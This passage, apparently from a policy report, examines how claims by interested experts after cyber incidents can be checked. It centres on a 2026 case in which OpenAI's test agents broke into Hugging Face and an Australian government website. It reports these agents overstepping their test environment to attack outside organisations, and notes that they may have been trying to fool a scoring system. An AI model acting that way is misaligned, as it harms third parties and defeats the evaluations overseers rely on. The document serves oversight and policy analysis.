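Investors had also been buying security shares for months. Okta's and CrowdStrike's shares had both risen by more than 80 percent since January. Without that day's jump, Okta's would still have been up by more than 40 percent and CrowdStrike's by more than 50 percent.

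CrowdStrike's George Kurtz told investors that AI was increasing both attacks and security spending. He may be right, but he would benefit if they believed him. Okta's managers said something more useful, which was that they still expected AI to have very little effect on the company's results for the financial year. Bank of America's analysts pointed this out even as they raised their rating of Okta's shares.

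No new law written in response to the incidents had taken effect by early December, so the predicted order of events still looks possible. Showing that the incidents increased spending would require comparing what customers bought after July with what they were already planning to buy.

### Old drafts and new rules

Most of what President Biden ordered after SolarWinds existed beforehand, and European officials had announced their Cyber Resilience Act before the Log4j flaw became known. There is less evidence for trimming, and it comes mainly from the software suppliers' attestations, which the government introduced after SolarWinds and later made optional for each agency.

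| Response in 2026 | Latest position | Relation to the incidents |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act (US House) | In committee in late November | Introduced two days after OpenAI's disclosure |
| FRONTIER Act (US House) | Revised text awaited in late November | Developed from a June draft |
| Hawley and Blumenthal's bill on evaluating AI | Sponsors were seeking a vote in mid-September | Introduced in September 2025 |
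| California's lawsuit | Filed on 16 November | Concerns the Hugging Face attack |
| EU investigations | Planned but not open on 6 December | Would use the existing AI Act |
| Australian regulator | Announced on 10 November | Announced in response to the June breach |

The AI Kill Switch Act shows that a bill can closely follow an incident without addressing it. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the bill on 23 July. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to slow them or shut them down (Congressman Ted Lieu, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH*, 2026). It would also let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown if a system could cause catastrophic harm.

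Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year. Companies would have 15 days to report an incident, and defying an emergency order could cost them $20 million a day. But the bill applies only to systems offered to others, and only to incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing".

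The attack on Hugging Face began in a test, and most of the agents ran on a model OpenAI had not released. A lawyer could argue that the agents had left the test by the time they attacked another company, but the bill still would not have covered an unreleased model. Two days is very little time to write a bill, so the sponsors probably had most of it ready, which would explain why it fits the incident so poorly.

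The EU has a similar problem. Its AI Act exempts research, and *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reported that lawyers disputed whether the Act applied to the two companies' tests. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as failures of risk assessment. If so, the Commission could fine each company up to 3 percent of its yearly sales. It could open formal investigations in December or January.

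Australia's plan fits the incidents better. The proposed standards would require security controls at every stage of a model's development as well as at its release, so they would cover testing. They would also require companies to tell the government quickly when a model acts against its developers' intentions. Albanese announced the plan after the incidents, when the gap was already clear.

The plan could still shrink. The review recommended only that the government "consider" compulsory reporting, and the government has not said how large the penalties would be. *Australia steps up response to AI* (The Straits Times, September 2026) gives 2027 as the expected start of new AI laws.

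Interested commentary may have affected Congress more than the break-in did. The break-in had been public since July, but Solender describes several new bipartisan efforts in the week after current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI warned about their own products in September. One of them, Jacob Coxon, had just resigned from Anthropic. Giving up a job is evidence that someone sincerely believes their warning, but not necessarily that the warning will prove correct.

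The timing may have another explanation, because the full reports on Hugging Face had come out only two weeks before. The warnings also mainly revived bills that already existed, as Kingdon's theory would predict. Lieu and the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act promoted their bills again. Senator Bernie Sanders announced a more drastic plan to ban "superintelligent" AI and pause advanced development until a federal regulator had set safety rules.

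Opposition was strong. House Speaker Mike Johnson signalled that the House would not act before a six-week recess and warned against smothering innovation. President Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax.

So far, the FRONTIER Act has become stricter, at least on paper. On 19 November one of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, published a summary under which states could keep laws that protect people more than the federal law does. The 20 campaign groups had asked for this two months earlier, but their letter does not pass the four-part test of influence. They addressed it to senators and did not mention the FRONTIER Act. No record links the letter to the change, and Lieu wanted the same thing.

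Most of the American bills and the EU's powers predate the incidents, which fits the first half of the prediction. But the prediction is about binding rules, and there are no new ones yet to examine or trim.

### One company in four roles

After earlier incidents, the important roles were spread among several organisations. In 2026 OpenAI had all of them.

| Role | SolarWinds | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
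| Source of the hazard | Russian intelligence, through SolarWinds' software | OpenAI |
| Main witness | FireEye | OpenAI, with Hugging Face for its own systems |
| Seller of defences | FireEye, Microsoft, CrowdStrike | OpenAI, security vendors |
| Advocate of new rules | Microsoft, FireEye | OpenAI, campaign groups |

According to The News International's *OpenAI, Google, 100+ firms warn of AI hacking surge* (2026), several signatories of the open letter, not only OpenAI, had seen their AI systems used in attacks that summer.

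These roles give a company conflicting incentives when it describes an incident. A company facing lawsuits benefits when people think the incident was minor. If it also sells defences, it benefits when they expect the next one to be serious, and if it wants a particular law, it benefits when they see the problem as industry-wide. The listener in Crawford and Sobel's model knows the size and direction of the expert's bias, but nobody outside OpenAI can easily work out the net effect of these competing interests.

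It is easier to judge each claim separately, as with OpenAI's admission about its safeguards and its description of its models' abilities.

A company's call for regulation is harder to classify. Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever sought rules that could bankrupt them. The question is reasonable because companies may expect the final rules to suit them. But the danger could still be real even if the request is self-interested, and the investigators from METR and Redwood found hundreds of agents attacking another company.

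OpenAI also had more control over the hazard than anyone had in the earlier cases. Microsoft could repair Windows but could not stop North Korea from using WannaCry. OpenAI decides which tests to run and which safeguards to use, so it can reduce the danger faster than any regulator. This control also means that the public depends on one company to cause fewer incidents, detect them and report them honestly.

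### How little three cases can prove

A pattern that appears in all three earlier cases could still be a coincidence. Something that happens after half of all incidents will happen after all three one time in eight. Anyone who checked 24 unrelated patterns of this kind would expect three to fit every case.

With three successes out of three, the true long-run rate could still be as low as 37 percent by the usual statistical standard. Even that figure assumes that the incidents were a random sample and did not affect one another. But WannaCry, SolarWinds and Log4j are famous, and so much evidence about them exists because they led to hearings, audits and official reports. Incidents that vendors talked about for a week and governments ignored may be much more common, but they would leave few documents.

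The cases also overlap. Microsoft's Brad Smith was a leading commentator on both WannaCry and SolarWinds, and the US government handled Log4j partly through a board it had created because of SolarWinds. Most of the evidence comes from the United States and Britain.

The check against 2026 also has weaknesses. Anyone drawing up predictions in December 2026 already knows what happened that year and can choose ones that succeed. Most of the evidence concerns a single company, so the year is closer to one new case than to several. Some verdicts also depend on judgment. A reader who gave more weight to OpenAI's remarks about other developers' models might decide that blame had moved after all.

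The two failed predictions are the most informative results because they show that early claims are not always exaggerated and that companies do not always blame somebody else. For a fairer test, researchers could publish their predictions before the next incident. They could then collect every severity claim made in the first week after each of the next 20 incidents, including obscure ones, and compare the claims with what was known a year later.

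## Ways to correct for conflicts of interest

Interested experts often have the best evidence, so excluding them would leave officials knowing less. Most proposed remedies either let these experts supply evidence while someone else draws the conclusions, or help the audience judge what the experts say.

### The Cyber Safety Review Board

The Atlantic Council argues that breached companies and the incident-response firms they hire are poorly placed to investigate impartially. The United States tried an alternative with the Cyber Safety Review Board (CSRB), which started work in early 2022.

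The board had 15 unpaid members, eight from federal agencies and seven from the private sector, ProPublica reported. Its chair, Robert Silvers, was a Homeland Security official, and its vice-chair was a Google security executive. It had no full-time staff or dedicated budget. It could not force anyone to provide evidence, because a president cannot grant that power by executive order.

President Biden had told the board to begin with SolarWinds, but Homeland Security's leaders assigned it Log4j instead. Silvers said others had already "closely studied" SolarWinds. Senator Wyden suspected that the department wanted to avoid documenting the government's negligence, though he had no direct evidence. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies, at first found that the board had not followed the president's order. After the department objected, the GAO accepted two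 other reviews instead. One was the Log4j report, which mentions SolarWinds only once outside its footnotes. The other was a secret White House review that the GAO had not seen.

The Cyber Safety Review Board's third review was much more useful. It examined how Chinese hackers used a stolen Microsoft key in 2023 to read email at 22 organisations, including the US commerce secretary's. *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) concluded that the intrusion was preventable and blamed a series of errors at Microsoft.

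The review also exposed a false explanation. In September 2023 Microsoft had published a blog post saying it had probably found the root cause. It admitted to the board in November that the post was inaccurate, but did not correct it until 12 March 2024, after the board had repeatedly asked about it. Microsoft still did not know how the hackers had obtained the key. Outsiders could hardly have discovered the error, because the evidence was in Microsoft's own records.

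*What's Next for the Cyber Safety Review Board?* (Greene, 2025) recounts that Microsoft's chief executive then told staff to put security ahead of other priorities. Greene led the team that drafted the order creating the board and later served on the board, so he had reason to present it as a success. But he also describes its design faults, the worst being its closeness to CISA, the agency that ran it. In late 2024, companies responding to Chinese intrusions into US telephone networks feared that CISA would pass what they told it to the board, and some were more comfortable talking to the FBI. An investigation can therefore slow the emergency response, so Greene advises waiting until an incident is over before investigating.

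In January 2025, the Trump administration dismissed the board's members, along with those of every other Homeland Security advisory committee, while the board was still reviewing the telephone intrusions. Bellovin (2025), in *DHS Axes All Advisory Committee Members*, predicted that any replacements would tell the department what it wanted to hear. Four Senate Democrats later asked the department to revive the board, according to MeriTalk. The administration kept the order that created the board but had appointed no new members by September 2025.

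Congress has since considered replacements. *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes Senator Ed Markey's proposal for a board with technical staff and the power to compel witnesses. The Senate would confirm the board's five members for five-year terms, and no more than three could belong to one party. *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that legislators from both parties proposed a cyber and AI review board in November.

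Fixed terms would make it harder for an administration to dismiss the members of Markey's board. But the board would review only attacks by AI agents that affect federal systems or critical infrastructure. Hugging Face, the target of the best-known attack of this kind, is not a federal agency and may not count as critical infrastructure, so the board might have no power to investigate that attack.

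### How air-crash investigators use manufacturers

The US National Transportation Safety Board lets interested experts help establish the facts of an air accident, but not write the conclusions. Under its "party" system, the airline, the aircraft's manufacturer and the makers of its parts can send only people with technical expertise, not lawyers or insurance investigators. These parties take no part in the analysis and do not review the final report, although they may submit their own recommendations.

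The NTSB also restricts what these companies say publicly during an investigation. In 2018 it removed Tesla from the investigation of a fatal crash after the company released details and suggested that the driver was at fault. Tesla said it had chosen to withdraw.

For cyber incidents, Knake and colleagues recommended the same combination of shared fact-finding and independent analysis. After the SolarWinds attack, FireEye could have supplied its evidence while someone else judged how hard the attack was to resist. Banning early statements would have done harm, because other victims needed the technical traces FireEye published. A better rule would let companies publish such traces immediately but leave questions of blame to the investigators.

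The comparison with aviation has limits. A crash investigation may involve an airline, an airport and a pilots' union, whereas the SolarWinds intruders entered about a hundred companies and nine agencies. Attackers would also study any published findings. The Harvard workshop report recommends publishing despite that risk, with some sections kept classified. It also recommends releasing preliminary findings early and correcting them later.

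Silvers told ProPublica that an independent agency would be "exceedingly expensive" and would compete for scarce experts. The expense can be roughly checked against the workshop report, which estimates that investigating every incident that cost more than $20 million would mean about 50 investigations in five years. The report also suggests that investigating a major break-in on one large network might take a dozen forensic specialists several months. If each investigation took a dozen specialists four months, ten a year would require about 40 full-time specialists. That excludes managers, lawyers and writers, but it is small for a federal agency. Silvers's concern about taking experts away from other work is more persuasive.

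Companies may also refuse to cooperate if their answers could be used against them in court. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Cyber Safety Review Board Should Investigate Major Historical Incidents* explains that giving a document to the board could weaken a company's right to withhold it in a lawsuit. Reviewing older incidents, after the lawsuits have ended, would reduce this problem, but the lessons would come too late to guide the first round of spending. Knake and colleagues instead suggested giving companies that speak openly some legal protection, without fully shielding those with poor security.

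### Evaluators inside AI companies

AI developers have begun to give outsiders access before an incident happens. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six METR staff had access similar to that of its own employees, and compared them to the examiners regulators station inside large banks. The following month, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, all of which study AI models.

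| Investigator | How it gets evidence | What the company under review controls |
|---|---|---|
| NTSB | Can demand documents and testimony | No part of the analysis |
| CSRB, 2022 to 2025 | Voluntary cooperation | Whether to cooperate |
| METR at Anthropic | Employee-like access for six staff | Narrow redactions, but no veto |
| OpenAI's four assessors | Access within an agreed scope | Redaction of confidential information; it can also request delays |

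METR's first major report under the new arrangement suggests that METR is willing to contradict Anthropic. On 5 November it estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025. It also said that Anthropic's August risk report had understated this acceleration. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, arguing that publishing it could help other developers move faster. That may be true, but readers then have to trust METR's account of evidence they cannot see. A regulator or a second evaluator could read the full version and say publicly whether the redacted evidence supports METR's conclusions.

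Comparing METR to a bank examiner overstates its independence, because a bank cannot refuse its examiner, while METR needs Anthropic's consent for access. METR's staff have admitted that a similar dependence on OpenAI influenced how they drafted their Hugging Face report. Compulsory audits like those in the FRONTIER Act could reduce this dependence, though less so if the company could choose and pay its own auditor. OpenAI supports parts of the act, according to CBS News.

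Evaluators also need employees who can tell them where to look. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* that the company said they had broken its policies on sensitive information. The three disputed this and accused OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said the company had told him the problem was how he communicated with METR. He said talking to METR was his job. OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

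The public evidence does not show who is right, but other employees may now hesitate to tell an evaluator something useful. The three researchers said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had already discouraged open disagreement. Access agreements could help by stating what employees may tell an evaluator without asking permission.

### A fast check on a claim about encryption

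Some claims can be checked with much less access. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, a type of encryption designed to resist quantum computers. An internal Claude model had found the results, which included a new quantum attack on certain lattice problems. Readers could easily have concluded that AI had broken the next generation of encryption.

By the end of that day, a panel of cryptographers called the Cryptography Incident Review Group had published its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography*. The panel found that the attack did not break the two main US standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. It expected the attack to improve and advised organisations to keep moving to encryption that resists quantum computers. NIST, which publishes the standards, said on 3 December that it remained confident in them. The panel's assessment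 is more useful than NIST's because NIST was defending its own work, although cryptographers may also have reputations tied to these standards.

The panel could work quickly because the papers contained the evidence, so nobody needed a company's private logs, and proof-checking software had already verified the mathematics. Few explanations of a break-in are so easy to check, but many include a technical claim that outsiders could test. In December 2021, for example, a standing panel could have tried the Log4j attack on 20 common products and reported how often it worked. Such a panel would be cheap, but its members would need to have no stake in the result, and companies would have to share their findings early.

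### Disclosure and recusal

The US House of Representatives requires witnesses from outside government to disclose federal contracts and foreign government payments related to the hearing, and to say whether they are directors or officers of an organisation with an interest in the subject. The Senate, which held the hearings on SolarWinds and Log4j, has no such rule covering all its committees. In either chamber, witnesses might not have to disclose which companies fund their think tank.

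Disclosing conflicts of interest takes little effort, but experiments suggest that it can encourage advisers to exaggerate or make them seem more expert. Disclosure may work better if committee staff prepare it and compare each recommendation with what the witness sells. When Brad Smith testified about SolarWinds, for example, staff could have pointed out which of his five precautions Microsoft sold. Legislators would still have had to decide how much to discount his advice, some of which was right.

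Recusal goes further by removing a conflicted person from a case. CISA's *Cyber Safety Review Board* (2024) explains that board members had to step aside from reviews of products made by their employers or their employers' competitors. CISA said four members had stepped aside from the Microsoft review and 12 had taken part. ProPublica counted six members who stepped aside, including three officials whose agencies sent replacements. The review's deputy chair, Dmitri Alperovitch, had co-founded CrowdStrike, a Microsoft competitor, but left it in 2020.

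Smith objected to a company's competitors sitting on a board that was investigating it. Representative Andrew Garbarino objected to the secrecy of the process, MeriTalk reported, and argued that executives could curry favour with CISA's director to gain a seat and then investigate their rivals. When ProPublica asked why the three officials had stepped aside, a Homeland Security spokesperson declined to say. Publishing the name of everyone who steps aside, with the reason, would partly answer Garbarino's objection and take almost no effort.

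Recusal removes people who understand the technology. Greene says recusals were frequent on the Cyber Safety Review Board (CSRB) and proposes letting it add temporary voting members. Recusal also cannot resolve a conflict that most of a board shares. More than half of the CSRB's members came from the federal government, and a review of SolarWinds would have examined the government's own failures. Herr (2024) told the Senate in written testimony that the board needed independence from both industry and government.

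### Hearing experts with opposed interests

A committee can get better evidence by also inviting someone who would lose if it accepted the first witness's answer. This worked at the SolarWinds hearing when Kurtz criticised Microsoft's login system and Smith had to reply. It failed on whether ordinary precautions could have stopped the implant, because only SolarWinds, of the four companies testifying, stood to gain from saying they could have. An official from the Internal Revenue Service, which had kept Orion off the internet, would have been a useful fifth witness.

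The House's new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus plans to bring AI developers, independent experts and officials together to brief legislators after incidents, according to *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns* (Smalley, 2026). Inviting witnesses from different groups does not guarantee that they will disagree. After the Australian breach, for instance, both OpenAI and the government had delays to explain. The caucus could first list the disputed questions, then look for a witness on each side of each one.

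Witnesses with opposing views are easy to invite but can create a false impression of balance, especially if each would take the same extreme position after any incident. Some questions are also better answered by testing than by debate. For example, Kryptos Logic settled much of the argument over Windows XP by trying to infect two versions of it.

### Compulsory incident reports

Compulsory reports give officials information that a company might prefer to leave out of its public account. If the forms are consistent, officials can also see how common a type of incident is, which nobody could establish after Log4j. Several laws already require such reports from AI developers or software makers, or soon will.

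| Law | Who must report | Deadline for a first report | Important limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the most advanced AI models | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Covers mainly deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large AI developers | 72 hours | Due to take effect in January 2027 |
| EU AI Act | Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models | Without undue delay | Lawyers dispute whether it covers internal tests |
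| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturers of products with digital parts | 24 hours | Covers severe incidents and flaws that attackers are using |

The Hugging Face attack shows how much a law's reach depends on its definitions. The attack injured nobody, so most of the categories in California's law did not apply. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A lawyer could argue either way about whether this covers agents that were trying to fool a scoring system.

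Reporting deadlines that start when a company discovers a breach can also allow long delays. An OpenAI agent entered the Australian website on 18 June. According to Johnson, OpenAI learned of this in August and sent its findings to a general government inbox on 10 September. If OpenAI discovered the breach late in August, it would have met a 15-day deadline. A 72-hour deadline would have required a report by 3 September at the latest, 11 weeks after the breach. A company that searches its logs less carefully discovers breaches later and so has a later deadline, which is why laws also need to require monitoring.

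The main objection is that reporting takes up staff time during an emergency and can give officials more forms than they can handle. A reporting system can also take years to set up. Congress passed a reporting law for critical infrastructure in March 2022, but CISA missed its October 2025 deadline for the detailed rules. Knake and colleagues would add a separate system for near misses, in which at least one defence worked. Companies have less to fear from describing an attack that failed, and investigators can still learn which precaution stopped it.

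### Scoring past claims

Listeners could judge a commentator more accurately if they had a record of that person's earlier forecasts. The Brier score, a standard measure of forecasting accuracy, is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it did not), so a lower score is better.

| Forecaster | Probability given to the two severe incidents | Probability given to the other eight | Average score |
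|---|---|---|---|
| Raises the alarm every time | 90% | 90% | 0.65 |
| Always gives the usual rate | 20% | 20% | 0.16 |
| Can partly tell them apart | 70% | 10% | 0.03 |

The constant alarmist correctly warned of both severe incidents and could advertise that fact. The score also counts the eight false alarms.

Most comments after an incident, including the open letter of August 2026, are too vague to score for accuracy. A journalist could ask the expert for a probability, a date and a measure, such as the chance that ten hospitals will report a Log4j break-in by March. Compulsory reports would then help show whether the prediction came true.

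Scoring experts' predictions takes little effort, but a warning that leads people to protect themselves may look like a false alarm. Asking for two probabilities of the predicted harm, one if organisations patch quickly and one if they do not, would partly solve this. Companies might also refuse to give probabilities. A reporter could publish the refusal, although a cautious expert may have good reasons for it.

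### Emergency measures with an end date

Officials often have to act before anyone has checked the early explanations. An expiry date makes them reconsider a measure once better evidence appears. The earlier cases suggest how long that evidence can take. Kaspersky's evidence against the Windows XP story appeared within ten days of WannaCry. The outside investigators' account of why OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face came about five weeks after OpenAI's first statement, and the Log4j review took seven months. A technical instruction might therefore need a review after two weeks, and a large purchase or a new legal duty after six months to a year.

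The emergency orders in the AI Kill Switch Act need a time limit. The Department of Homeland Security would issue them in consultation with the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). Each order could expire after a fixed period unless the department published new evidence for it, with any dangerous technical details removed.

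Expiry dates have a mixed record. After the attacks of September 2001, Congress set 16 surveillance provisions in the USA PATRIOT Act to expire at the end of 2005, but in 2006 it made 14 permanent. Expiry dates can also cause useful measures to lapse. A 2015 law that protected companies when they shared information about cyber threats expired on 30 September 2025, as the government shut down, and Congress did not restore it until November. A review date works better if an independent body has to publish its findings beforehand, so that legislators have something new to consider.

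### Reading a comment in the first week

Readers can ask six questions about a comment, since they cannot wait for an official review. One such comment is OpenAI's statement of 21 July 2026, which described the Hugging Face incident as "unprecedented".

1. **What exactly is the claim?** The word could refer to the number of agents, their skill or the lack of human instructions. One version that people could check is that no AI agent had previously broken into an outside organisation on its own initiative.
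2. **What does the speaker gain from it?** An unprecedented event sounds harder to foresee, which helps a company facing lawsuits. The word also makes OpenAI's models sound powerful. Admitting that its own agents were responsible was a statement against interest, but calling the attack unprecedented was not clearly one.
3. **Could the speaker have seen the evidence?** OpenAI had records of its own agents. It did not have other developers' records, so it could not know that nothing similar had happened elsewhere.
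4. **How many separate sources are there?** Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) and Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026) both repeated the word, and both attributed it to OpenAI. Representative Lieu's office put the Politico article on its website. That makes one source.
5. **Would the speaker have said it anyway?** Suppose OpenAI had a 90 percent chance of using the word if the claim was true and a 60 percent chance if it was false. The likelihood ratio is 1.5, so a reader who began at 50 percent should move only to 60 percent.
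6. **What has to be decided now?** An organisation that used Hugging Face had good reason to replace its access keys that week, because the attackers had taken some. That decision did not depend on whether the attack was the first of its kind. A decision to buy new monitoring software could wait for the technical report OpenAI promised on 24 July.

The version of the claim that could be checked was false. One of OpenAI's agents had entered the Australian government website on 18 June, a month before the statement, and the company did not find out until August.
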